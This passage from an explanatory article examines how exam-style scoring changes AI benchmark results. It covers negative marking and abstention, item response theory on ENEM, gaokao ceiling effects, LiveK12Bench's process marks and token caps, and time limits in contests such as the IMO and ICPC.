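| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

On accuracy, o4-mini is slightly ahead. Any penalty above about a twenty-fifth of a mark would reverse the order.

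Applying a penalty afterwards isn't quite fair to a model that wasn't given the rule, though. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the prompt, as exams print it on the cover. They tested this in a later version of their work, published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA right and o4-mini got 20.6%. When the prompt included a rule that wrong answers would be penalized no more than blanks, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini got 20.2%. The first comparison therefore measured willingness to guess as well as knowledge.

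In another experiment, they had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Without a scoring rule in the prompt, this check lowered accuracy for all four. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, fell from 71% to 61%. But with a penalty of one mark for each wrong answer, the check raised all four models' scores, and Gemini's rose from 43 to 52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

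It is less clear that models act on a penalty when told about it. The four models in that experiment abstained more often as the stakes rose, but not enough. With penalties of three and nine marks, they all scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by leaving every question blank. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports even less caution among 11 models given school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions, with penalties of up to 100 marks. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, that means an average of about minus nine marks per question. The type of question may explain part of the difference, because models can probably detect a missing fact, such as an obscure date, more easily than a mistake in their reasoning.

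Negative marking adds no information about a model that never abstains. Its score is p − (1 − p)L, where p is its accuracy and L is the penalty for a wrong answer, so the penalty doesn't change how such models rank. It can change the ranking only when models abstain at different rates.

Models can learn to abstain more. Mohamadi and colleagues trained versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics with different penalties for wrong answers. The version trained without a penalty solved 88.6% of the problems and got the rest wrong. The version trained with a penalty of 10 left about a third unanswered, solved about 63%, and got only 2.75% wrong. This second version would do much worse on an accuracy leaderboard, but on an exam with that penalty it would score about 35 out of 100, while the first would score about −25.

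The penalty is hard to justify for general use because an invented fact does much more harm in a prescription than in a pub quiz, and users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. When people take exams, negative marking also tends to reward those who judge risk well, a skill the examiner may or may not want to measure.

### Ability on the Brazilian scale

ENEM, the Brazilian entrance exam, weights each multiple-choice question based on candidates' answers, using the item response formula. Taschetto and Fileto scored ten models this way on the 2022 and 2023 exams.

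Each exam paper has 45 questions in each of four domains. The authorities had cancelled one mathematics question each year, which left 358 questions in total. The models saw three solved examples before each question, and in some runs the examples included the working. Taschetto and Fileto used the setting that makes answers as repeatable as possible. They left out the essay, which has its own marking.

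They also estimated a separate ability for each domain, using a model with four abilities fitted to candidates' answers. In that model, results in one domain help estimate ability in the others. These estimates differ by at most 0.12 from estimates made from each domain alone. Each cell below gives accuracy, then estimated ability in standard deviations above or below the human average.

| Model | Whole exam | Mathematics | Natural sciences | Human sciences | Languages |
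|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.4% / 2.74 | 84.4% / 2.68 | 95.6% / 2.64 | 100% / 2.79 | 97.8% / 2.32 |
| o1 | 91.7% / 2.25 | 80.0% / 2.34 | 93.3% / 2.39 | 97.8% / 2.06 | 95.6% / 1.99 |
| o3-mini | 90.5% / 2.24 | 84.1% / 2.37 | 93.3% / 2.67 | 97.8% / 2.56 | 86.7% / 1.38 |
| o4-mini | 84.4% / 1.74 | 73.3% / 2.02 | 93.3% / 2.49 | 91.1% / 1.25 | 80.0% / 0.98 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.4% / 1.27 | 68.2% / 1.69 | 66.7% / 1.70 | 82.2% / 1.20 | 84.4% / 1.22 |
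| GPT-4o | 74.9% / 1.73 | 29.5% / −0.42 | 80.0% / 1.79 | 95.6% / 2.04 | 93.3% / 1.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.1% / 1.70 | 36.4% / 0.41 | 77.8% / 1.81 | 82.2% / 1.07 | 91.1% / 1.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.1% / 1.20 | 20.5% / −0.86 | 62.2% / 1.23 | 82.2% / 1.17 | 86.7% / 1.31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.1% / 0.74 | 31.8% / −0.62 | 44.4% / 0.34 | 77.8% / 0.97 | 77.8% / 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 52.5% / 0.74 | 27.3% / 0.80 | 28.9% / −0.56 | 80.0% / 0.86 | 73.3% / 0.81 |

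DeepSeek R1 got 135 of the 179 questions right and GPT-4o got 134, but GPT-4o ranked higher under the official rule. R1 got 30 of the 44 mathematics questions right and GPT-4o got 13, while GPT-4o did better in every other domain. Mathematics was the hardest domain for people, and the official rule partly discounts correct answers to hard questions from someone who misses easy ones, because those answers look like lucky guesses. This probably explains R1's lower overall estimate, though R1 may be much better at mathematics than at the other domains.

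Accuracy by domain, 68% against 30%, already shows which of the two to use for mathematics, so we don't need item response theory to see that difference. A section minimum would also reveal it. All ten models got more than half of the questions right overall, but with a minimum of 40% in each domain, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini and both Llama models would fail in mathematics.

Two models with the same accuracy in a domain can have different ability estimates. In human sciences, o1 and o3-mini both got 44 of 45 questions right, but their estimates are 2.06 and 2.56. Missing an easy question that separates weak and strong candidates well lowers the estimate more than missing a hard one.

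Some of the estimates are hard to believe. Llama 4 Scout got 12 mathematics questions right and Maverick got 14, but Scout's estimated ability is 1.4 standard deviations higher. With five options per question, blind guessing would get about nine right, so both scores are close to chance, and the ability estimates depend heavily on which questions each model happened to get right. The percentages also suggest that the models didn't all face the same questions, since in mathematics o3's score corresponds to 38 out of 45 and o3-mini's to 37 out of 44.

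### Close to full marks

The table has one perfect score, o3's 45 out of 45 in human sciences. The answers alone can't tell us how high to place it, because the higher we suppose its ability to be, the more probable a perfect score becomes. The estimate is 2.79 rather than infinity only because the rule also uses a prior, which is an assumption about how common each level of ability is before anyone looks at the answers:

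estimated ability = ∫ θ L(θ) f(θ) dθ / ∫ L(θ) f(θ) dθ

Here θ is a possible level of ability, L(θ) is the probability of the observed answers at that level, and f(θ) is the prior. For ENEM, f is a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it puts about 0.3% of people above 2.79.

The prior affects ability estimates much more near full marks than in the middle of the scale. Suppose a simplified test has 45 questions, all of difficulty 0, under the Rasch model. For someone who gets 25 right, the estimate is about 0.2, and doubling the standard deviation of the prior hardly changes it. For someone who gets all 45 right, doubling it raises the estimate from 2.8 to 4.1.

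The prior is reasonable for a Brazilian school-leaver, who comes from the population it describes, but we don't have that reason to use it for o3. o3's 2.79 is roughly the ability we would estimate for a Brazilian candidate who made no mistakes.

Models that get a perfect score on the same questions get the same estimate, however much they differ. This is a ceiling effect, the loss of information when test-takers score close to full marks. Taschetto and Fileto published their study in September 2025, and newer models would cluster even more closely at the top of the table. In June 2026, the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi reported in *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026) that the assistant Yuanbao had scored 150 out of 150 in mathematics and 142 out of 150 in Chinese on the gaokao, China's university entrance exam. That mathematics paper can't show whether another model is better than Yuanbao.

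A section also stops affecting the ranking when every model gets full marks in it, however many marks it carries. In the example at the start, if both models had answered all 20 short questions correctly, the ranking would have depended only on the four problems, even though the short questions carry 40 of the 100 marks.

### Eight models take the gaokao

A June 2026 test of AI models on the gaokao shows how totals work when most models score near the maximum. The Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News reported it in *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026). Its education institute gave eight Chinese and American models papers in nine subjects, using the same prompts and each model's highest thinking setting. Two experienced teachers independently marked the essays and other long answers without knowing which model had written them.

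Candidates in Guangdong take Chinese, mathematics and English, worth 150 marks each, and three other subjects worth 100 each, for a maximum of 750. The institute calculated a science total with physics, chemistry and biology, and a humanities total with history, politics and geography. Claude Opus 4.8 and Spark X2, from the Chinese company iFlytek, shared first place in science with 708 marks, or 94.4%. In humanities, only Spark X2 got more than 700, and Claude came fifth, so Claude's rank depended on which three of the six other subjects were counted.

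According to the Yangcheng Evening News, the leading models had similar scores, and balance across subjects decided the ranking. GLM-5.2, whose results were uneven, came last in science. Qwen 3.7 Max wrote the best essay, with 57 marks out of 60, but came seventh. The worst essay got 53, so Qwen's essay gained it at most four marks over any other model.

Balance between subjects mattered here because the models were so close to full marks. A model that already has 145 out of 150 in mathematics can gain at most five more marks there, which won't make up for losing 20 in Chinese. A total doesn't reward balance in itself, since 140 and 100 add up to the same as 120 and 120. But when scores are near the maximum, strong subjects can't offset weak ones much, so a total starts to work like a rule that sets a minimum score for each section.

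The institute reconstructed the papers by comparing copies that circulated online, so some questions may differ from the real ones. It used Shandong province's geography paper because it didn't have the complete Guangdong one, which affects the humanities totals but not the 708. Each model also answered each question only once. If a model's marks varied between runs with a standard deviation of just two points per hundred on each paper, its total would have a standard deviation of about six marks, and the gap between two models would have one of about nine. Small differences in rank are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

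### What a total leaves out

The main objection to a total is that it hides where a model fails. Model A got its 55 marks from 20 short questions and one problem. A model that solved three problems but answered only five short questions would also get 55, and a teacher who wanted help with long proofs would much prefer it. Similarly, GPT-4o's 74.9% on ENEM doesn't show that it got fewer than a third of the mathematics questions right. Publishing the section scores along with the total, as exam boards often do for candidates, solves this problem.

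Researchers generally don't need to run a whole exam to get a weighted total. They can rescore logged answers, provided that the log covers the same questions and someone has recorded what each is worth. The exam still contributes weights that people chose for a reason before any model took the test.

But researchers can't tell from a log how a model would have answered under a different scoring rule. If they deduct marks for wrong answers afterwards, they are still scoring answers the model gave without being told about the penalty. GPT-5-mini left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered when nobody told it how its answers would be scored, and 1.5% when it was told that wrong answers carried no penalty.

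## What happens to scores when a benchmark imitates a full exam?

LiveK12Bench, which Wang and colleagues at Tencent and Zhejiang University released in May 2026, combines several features of an exam. Its 2,114 questions come from 200 Chinese high school papers in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, all published in 2026. Each question keeps its marks from the original paper, and models lose marks for faulty reasoning. In one version of the test, models see pictures of the exam pages instead of typed questions. The team tested 12 models and concluded that even the most advanced had plenty of room for improvement.

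A model can get the questions in one of three ways. For the 1,096 questions without figures, it gets plain text. For the other 1,018, it gets the text and the figures, already cropped from the page. In exam mode, which works for any question, it gets images of full pages and the number of the question to answer, so it has to find the question, match it with the right diagram and read both.

### From answers to exam marks

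In all three modes, the model writes out a solution and boxes its final answers. Three other language models then mark it by comparing the answers with the key and the working with a reference solution, looking for three types of error. In one check, such a panel matched human experts' verdicts on the reasoning about 90% of the time.

A condition interpretation error is a misreading of what the question gives. GPT-5 made this mistake on a physics question when it read a value off a graph of distance divided by time as if it were a velocity. A logical assumption error means relying on something the question doesn't support. A deductive reasoning error is a step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. The judges count only the original mistake, not the errors that result from it, much as examiners do.

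Suppose a question carries V marks, split equally between its parts, and the model earns O of them for correct final answers. If the judges find e of the three types of error, the process score is

P = V − 3e

and the exam score gives equal weight to process and answers:

exam score = ½ × P × (O / V) + ½ × O

On a 12-mark question with three parts, a model that gets two parts right has an O of 8. If the judges find one type of error, P is 9. The process half of the score is then ½ × 9 × 8/12 = 3 marks and the answer half is ½ × 8 = 4, for a total of 7 out of 12. Plain accuracy would give the model zero because one of the three answers is wrong.

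The formula simplifies to O × (1 − 1.5e / V). If all the answers are right, each type of error costs 1.5 marks, however many marks the question carries:

| Marks for the question | Process score with one type of error | Exam score if all answers are right | Share of full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 10.5 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 70% |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 25% |

On a three-mark question, a single error removes all the process marks. On a two-mark question with a correct answer, two types of error would give a total of −1, unless the software sets a minimum of zero, which is not in the published formulas. Because the formula counts types of error, five misreadings lose no more marks than one.

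Examiners give process marks differently. *What a difference two years make* (2026) describes a handwritten physics exam marked against 95 criteria, worth 69.5 points in all. A student earns points for each criterion met, including for steps that follow consistently from an earlier mistake. In LiveK12Bench, a model can only lose process marks, and it gets none unless at least part of its answer is right. On the flowerbed problem from the A-level paper, a candidate with one wrong term in the derivative could still score four out of six, while LiveK12Bench's formula would give the same solution zero.

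LiveK12Bench's scoring formula is harsher than a real exam on multiple-choice questions, which make up 70% of the benchmark. A pupil who picks the right option gets full marks whatever the reasoning behind it, while a model with the same answer can lose half its marks or more. So a model's exam score on LiveK12Bench isn't the mark a Chinese school would have given it.

### How much the scores change

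Exam scoring raised some results and lowered others, as GPT-5's scores show:

| Subject | Accuracy | Process score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.7 | 83.1 | 85.5 |
| Physics | 70.9 | 68.8 | 72.7 |
| Chemistry | 59.3 | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| Biology | 71.6 | 44.1 | 53.7 |

In mathematics, GPT-5 would have scored 88.1 for its answers alone. Using the exam's marks and giving credit for correct parts therefore raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, and flawed reasoning then lowered the score by 2.6. In biology, both the marking and the reasoning lowered the score. If the exam score is the average of the process and answer scores, as the formula implies, GPT-5 got about 63 for its answers. It lost about eight points because of how the marks were distributed and about ten more because of its reasoning.

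Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results in chemistry and biology to the wider range of topics and to long questions with several images and parts. The fixed penalty may also lower these scores. On Chinese papers, multiple-choice questions are often worth five or more marks in mathematics but only two or three in biology and chemistry, where the same penalty removes a larger share of a question's marks.

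The order of the models hardly changed. This table gives each model's average over the four subjects, from the results for the March 2026 questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.2 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.1 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8 | 79.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.6 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.9 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.8 | 70.6 at most |
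| GLM-5 | 72.4 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5 | 71.1 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.9 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 60.1 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 20.4 |

Of the 66 possible pairs of models, only GPT-5 and GLM-5 changed places. The published results would also put Qwen3-VL-32B ahead of the larger model in its family, but only because they list its chemistry score as 76.2. Its process score in chemistry was 44.8, so it could have scored at most 72.4 even with every answer right, and that would still place it below the larger model.

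Exam scoring changed the gaps between models more than their order. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B are level on accuracy but nine points apart on exam score. In biology, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B both got 86.7% of the questions right, but Kimi's exam score was 73.2 and Qwen's was 55.3. If the judges were right about Qwen's reasoning, that difference matters when choosing a model to explain biology to pupils. But the exam scores add almost nothing to what accuracy already shows about which model is best.

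### The fall from 79 to 53

The paper's abstract reports a larger drop, with GPT-5's score falling from 79 to 53 once the team also scored its reasoning for soundness and efficiency. It's hard to see how the team arrived at these numbers, because none of the results tables gives either one as an overall score for GPT-5. Its averages over the four subjects are 71.1 for accuracy and 64.0 for the exam score, a fall of about seven points instead of 26. Weighting the subjects by their number of questions makes the fall slightly smaller.

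Efficiency also cannot explain a lower exam score, because the formula does not include answer length. According to the official code page from Wang and colleagues, the overall score combines only answers and process.

Some of the other numbers don't fit the formula either. On one special set of questions, GPT-5 got 83.0 for answers and 56.0 for process, which average 69.5, but its published overall score is 61.0. Until the team explains these differences, it is safer to rely on comparisons within one table than on any single headline figure.

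### Do new papers make a difference?

The team also tested five of the models on 358 questions from papers released around June 2025. All five got higher exam scores on these older questions, by an average of 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models had seen some of the older papers in training.

This explanation fits GPT-5's result poorly. GPT-5 scored 4.7 points higher on the older papers, but it came out in August 2025, and developers usually stop collecting most of their training data months before a release. Easier papers in 2025 would also raise all five scores.

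### Right answers with flawed reasoning

A candidate can get a multiple-choice question right by elimination or a lucky guess. To see how often models do this, Wang and colleagues assembled the Rigorous Process Set, questions with a lot of given information where they thought such guesses were likely. On this set, GPT-5 scored 83.0 for answers and 56.0 for process, so it earned 67% (56.0/83.0) of the process marks available on the questions it answered correctly. Gemini 3 Pro earned 85%.

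Wang and colleagues conclude that models often get these questions right by luck, but the fixed penalty exaggerates the problem. If every question carried three marks, a correct solution with a single flaw, however minor, would lose all three. A model with one flaw in each of a third of its correct solutions would then keep 67% of its process marks.

The questions in the special set are also fairly ordinary. GPT-5's process score on the full benchmark, averaged over the four subjects, is 58.5, which is 2.5 points higher than its score on the special set. The gap for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.2 points, and Qwen3-VL-235B did slightly better on the special set than on the full benchmark. If the selected questions were especially open to lucky guesses, we would expect a larger difference.

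The judges also see only a model's written solution. GPT-5 reasons in private before it writes an explanation, so a faulty explanation may follow sound reasoning, or the reverse. Human examiners have the same difficulty with candidates who work in their heads. A mistake in the written solution still matters to a pupil trying to learn from it, but it is weaker evidence about how the model found the answer.

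### Long answers cut short

LiveK12Bench measures the length of answers separately from the exam score. One measure gives a correct answer of length l tokens this much credit:

1 + 0.15 × ln(4,096 / l)

A correct answer of 4,096 tokens scores 1, one of 1,024 tokens scores about 1.21, and one of 16,384 tokens scores about 0.79. Because short correct answers can score more than 1, the overall result isn't a percentage and can be higher than accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6 in mathematics with an accuracy of 87.2%, because its correct answers were short.

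The other measure cuts answers off at a fixed length. Wang and colleagues used it on questions that tend to lead models to reason at length. With a limit of about 3,200 tokens, a tenth of the normal allowance, most models' accuracy fell by about half.

Even a limit of half the normal length changed the ranking far more than exam marking did. Under the limit, Gemini 3 Flash fell from first of the 12 models on this set, with 77.0% accuracy, to seventh, with 63.8%. GPT-5 lost only one point, from 61.7% to 60.7%. Like the cap in *Classroom Final Exam*, this limit applies to each question separately.

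The exam formula softens the effect of a cut-off in one respect. In an example from the same set, GPT-5 solved the first part of a geometry problem and ran out of time before the second. Accuracy counts the whole problem as a failure, while the exam score gives credit for the first part.

### Pictures of whole pages

Exam mode produced the largest drops in accuracy in the study. Wang and colleagues tested it on 200 questions, 50 from each subject, with difficult layouts, such as questions that continue on another page or are far from their diagrams. They report that accuracy was 26 to 38 points lower than with typed questions and cropped figures.

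However, the two figures they compare don't seem to come from the same questions. The "standard" accuracies they give for the difficult layouts are identical, for all 12 models, to their accuracies on all the mathematics questions. Mathematics was GPT-5's best subject by far, so some of its fall may come simply from adding chemistry, physics and biology. Comparing the page-image scores with the average over four subjects is fairer, though still not ideal:

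| Model | Typed, all mathematics | Typed, average of four subjects | Page images, difficult layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.3 | 86.2 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.0 | 82.6 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.2 | 82.8 | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.9 | 80.1 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5 | 82.7 | 71.1 | 38.0 |

One of the published tables lists GPT-5's score as 50.4 instead of 38.0. With 200 questions, each is worth half a percentage point, so of the two scores only 38.0 is possible.

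Even in the fairer comparison, the models scored at least 23 points lower with page images. But the questions with difficult layouts may also be harder in other ways. The team could settle this by giving the models the same 200 questions in typed form.

Ga and Chang (2025), in *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test*, gave three models the same 20 multiple-choice questions in three formats: images of whole pages, separate images of each question, and typed text with the figures attached. The questions came from the earth science paper that Korean university applicants sat in November 2024. With whole pages, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 8% of the marks, GPT-4o 14% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 28%. Random guessing would get 20% on average.

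Many of these errors came from misreading the page. GPT-4o, for instance, mistook a question about a galaxy's spectrum for one about a meteorite. The task was also a little harder than the exam itself, because the prompt required the models to copy out the questions as well as answer them. The three models still got 36 of their 60 answers wrong when the text was typed, so reading wasn't the only problem.

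Newer models read images much better. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* tested GPT-5.5 on 376 middle school mathematics questions that require the picture to answer. It got about 93% right, compared with 88% for GPT-5.4. Some of the questions that no model solved were faulty, with an image that wouldn't open or too little information. The test used single questions rather than crowded pages, but the results suggest that the low page-image scores of 2025 and early 2026 are a poor guide to the best models at the end of 2026.

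A benchmark with page images measures reading and subject knowledge together. That's appropriate if pupils are going to photograph their homework and send it to a chatbot. Typed questions are better for finding out whether a model understands earth science, because the model can't get them wrong by confusing two columns of text.

### A whole paper in one session

Even in exam mode, LiveK12Bench has the model answer one numbered question at a time. The code page describes the input as "full-paper screenshots + per-question instructions". The model never has to decide which question to do first or when to give up on one, and time spent on question 3 doesn't reduce the time left for question 18.

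Most researchers who test models on exams separate the questions in this way. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) put 433 questions to four models in two languages, using a program that opened a new conversation for each of the 3,464 answers. This stops one answer from influencing the next, but some exam questions are meant to build on earlier answers. In *Exploring Durham University Physics exams with Large Language Models* (2023), candidates had to use their answer to an earlier part in many questions. The researchers first sent the models their previous answers along with each new question. They later stopped doing this and asked the markers to record every case in which a model lacked information it needed.

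Other researchers have reproduced how an exam is marked more closely than how it is taken. In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), researchers copied ChatGPT's answers onto an exam paper by hand and put it among the students' papers, as Walker and colleagues later did in mathematics. The teaching assistants who marked it didn't know about the experiment. When ChatGPT used GPT-4, it did about as well as the average student.

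Few studies have a model answer an entire official exam paper in one session. The closest evidence comes from studies that put several benchmark questions into one prompt. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on seven benchmarks this way, telling the models to answer the questions one by one. Each question appeared once in every position, so that none benefited from always coming first.

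For DeepSeek R1, the effect of facing several questions at once depended on how hard they were. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it got 96.2% right both one at a time and with three to 12 at once. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, its accuracy fell from 81.7% on single problems to an average of 52.5% with two to five at once. Raising the token limit from 32,000 to 128,000 made almost no difference in a further test, so the fall wasn't simply due to running out of tokens. Pan and colleagues attribute much of it to overthinking, which means continuing to reason long after it has stopped being useful.

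Asking several questions at once also revealed differences between models that had scored about the same on separate questions. On a set of 500 competition problems, two versions of DeepSeek R1 got 93.0% and 94.6% when they answered one problem at a time. With several problems in the prompt, the smaller version fell to 66.8% and the larger one to 89.0%, a difference nobody could have worked out from the logs of their separate answers.

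Grouping questions doesn't always lower accuracy. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) gave two models batches of questions from 13 datasets. The models used fewer reasoning tokens than with single questions, and their accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The effect may depend on the model as well as on the difficulty of the questions. On GSM8K, where DeepSeek R1 lost no accuracy, Pan and colleagues found that the smaller S1.1-32B's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 61.1%.

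In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real exam by adding marks and a single token budget for the whole exam. They built 50 exams at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 competition mathematics problems) and gave them to seven models. Each model saw all the problems and their marks at the start, could work in any order, and was told that the aim was to earn as many marks as possible. After the budget ran out, the researchers asked the model for its final answers.

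The models mostly worked through the problems in the order they appeared on the exam. The correlation between a problem's position and when a model worked on it was 0.68. They also put less effort into later problems, especially on longer exams. The correlation between position and effort went from −0.17 with five problems to −0.48 with 20.

Models put barely any more effort into problems that were worth more marks. Fan and colleagues assigned each problem from 1 to 15 marks at random, so that its marks were unrelated to its difficulty or position. The correlation between marks and effort was zero in the shortest exams and 0.11 in the longest. Models did put more effort into harder problems, but mainly because they kept going once they were stuck.

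As a result, the models didn't seriously attempt many of the problems in the longer exams. The five smaller models, which the researchers ran on their own computers, seriously attempted 80% of the problems in the five-question exams and 40% in the 20-question ones. DeepSeek-V4 Flash seriously attempted only 23% of the problems in the longest exams. These percentages depend on the budget, and the models would presumably have got further with a larger one. The budget is a less convincing explanation for their lack of attention to marks. When the researchers told the models to plan how to use their budget, the models spread their effort more evenly but still didn't favour the problems worth more marks.

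Answering questions in order works well enough for a candidate who has time to finish. But on the A-level mathematics paper, a model that ran out of tokens halfway through the questions could lose well over half the marks, because the first four questions carry only five of the 100.

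## What does a time limit test in a machine?

A model that runs out of tokens halfway through an exam resembles a candidate who runs out of time, but whether they have failed at the same thing depends on why the exam has a time limit.

Exam boards limit time partly because halls and invigilators cost money. A limit also keeps the task the same for everyone, since a mark would be hard to interpret if one candidate worked for two hours and another for two days. Neither reason implies that examiners want fast candidates. In England, many candidates with disabilities get 25% extra time, which would be hard to justify if the exam were meant to test speed.

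### Speeded tests and power tests

In a power test, candidates have enough time to try every question, so their scores depend on which questions are too hard for them. In a speeded test, many candidates run out of time. A typing test is an extreme example, because the task is easy and candidates differ only in pace. Most exams are somewhere in between. *Methods for Measuring Speededness* (Cintron, 2021) defines speededness as the extent to which a time limit alters a test-taker's performance. Signs of speededness include random guessing, rushed work and many unanswered questions.

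A common rule of thumb is that a test is not speeded if at least 80% of candidates reach the last question and nearly all reach the three-quarter point. In the 20-problem exams that Fan and colleagues gave to models, the smaller models seriously attempted only 40% of the problems, so the exams were very speeded by this standard.

*Speeded Tests and Power Tests* compared how well speeded and power tests predicted the course grades of 649 new students at one institution. Speeded tests predicted grades better in short sessions, and power tests did better in long ones. A likely reason is that candidates can answer only a few questions in a short session unless they work fast, and luck has a large effect on a score based on a few questions.

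A time limit also tests abilities that an untimed exam would miss, such as fluency. A candidate who knows a standard derivative writes it down in seconds, while one who has to work it out has less time for the rest of the exam. For a model, the closest equivalent is the number of tokens it needs to reach an answer. LiveK12Bench's token cap showed that this number differs a lot between models.

Candidates also have to divide their effort between questions, which few benchmarks require of a model. Endurance is harder to test in a model. A candidate may make careless mistakes in the third hour because she is tired, but a model that gets each question in a new conversation starts the last one in the same state as the first. If all the questions are in one conversation, its accuracy may fall, as Pan and colleagues found, but the cause isn't tiredness and a rest wouldn't help.

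### Clock, tokens, money and attempts

A two-hour limit restricts how much work a person can do, because she can't work on 20 questions simultaneously and rarely has time to solve the same problem 16 times and pick the best answer. A model can do both within the limit if someone pays for enough chips.

Suppose a model takes a two-hour paper with 20 problems. It makes 16 attempts at each problem, and all 320 attempts run at the same time. Each one takes 30,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, or 10 minutes, and a million tokens cost $10. Leaving aside the work of choosing between the attempts, the same run passes some limits and fails others:

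| Limit | What the run used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 10 minutes | Pass |
| 32,000 tokens per attempt | 30,000 tokens | Pass |
| 1 million tokens for the paper | 9.6 million tokens | Fail |
| $20 for the paper | $96 | Fail |
| One attempt per problem | 16 attempts | Fail |

On a machine that could run only one attempt at a time, the same work would take more than 53 hours, so clock time depends on the hardware as well as the model.

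A token limit doesn't have that problem, but some models need more computing per token than others. The computing needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) used to produce it. DeepSeek V4 Flash uses about 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token, so with the same amount of computing it can write far more than a model that uses ten times as many. A limit on total computing would be fairer, but companies rarely publish that figure. Price is a convenient substitute that also accounts for parallel attempts, although it changes whenever a company changes its rates.

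The number of attempts matters most when a model sometimes gets a problem right. If it has a 20% chance on each independent attempt, it has a 97% chance of at least one correct answer in 16. Extra attempts help only if something can pick out the correct answer. In a programming contest, the judge does that by accepting or rejecting each submission, but a candidate in a written exam gets no such feedback on her drafts.

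Researchers can also apply a time limit after a run by counting late answers as wrong. But as with penalties added afterwards, the model answered without being told the rule.

### Contests under a real clock

The main results under a real clock come from contests, a hiring test and a set of research problems:

| Test | System | Limit | Result | Computing | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | 4.5 hours per session | 35 of 42 points | Not disclosed | Google, with official marking |
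| Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 4.5 hours per session | 35 of 42 points | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 5 hours | 10 of 12 problems | Not disclosed | Google, under the organisers' guidance |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | OpenAI's models | 5 hours | 12 of 12 problems | Not disclosed | The contest's onsite AI track |
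| Anthropic hiring test, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | Above every applicant | Parallel attempts, amount not disclosed | Anthropic |
| Mathematical Olympiad, 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | Length not stated | 42 of 42 points | Not disclosed | RedNote, with official marking |
| First Proof, 2026 | ProofCouncil | 24 hours | 9 of 10 problems | $1,888 | First Proof |
| First Proof, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 24 hours | 7 of 10 problems | $36 | First Proof |

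The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school-age contestants six problems in two timed sessions. Google's 2024 entry solved four problems, enough for a silver medal, but it needed two to three days of computing, which exceeded the time limit. Experts also had to translate the problems into a formal language first. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that its 2025 entry worked from the official wording and finished within the limit.

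OpenAI said it tested its model in 2025 under "the same rules as human contestants", with no tools or internet (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). But it didn't officially enter the IMO, according to GDN Online, and the organisers couldn't verify how much computing the AI models had used or whether people had helped (Himalaya Times, 2025). We therefore know that these systems worked within a human time limit, but not how many attempts they made in that time.

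The ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, gives more weight to speed. It ranks teams by the number of problems they solve and breaks ties by time, adding up the minutes from the start of the contest to each solution. Every rejected submission on a problem that a team eventually solves adds another 20 minutes.

Gemini started 10 minutes after the human teams. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours, for a combined time of 677 minutes, which would have ranked it second among the university teams. It solved nothing more in the last two hours. This suggests that it was limited by the difficulty of the remaining problems rather than by time, though it might have solved another in a much longer contest.

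OpenAI's system solved 11 problems with its first submission for each and the hardest with its ninth, according to the company's statement in VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI*. Eight rejections would add 160 minutes to a human team's time in a tie-break, but there was no tie because the best human team solved only 11 problems.

The other resources weren't equal. Three people on an ICPC team share one computer, whereas OpenAI used several models. GPT-5 solved 11 problems and an experimental model solved the last one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. The models could run and test their code but had no internet access (Willison, 2025).

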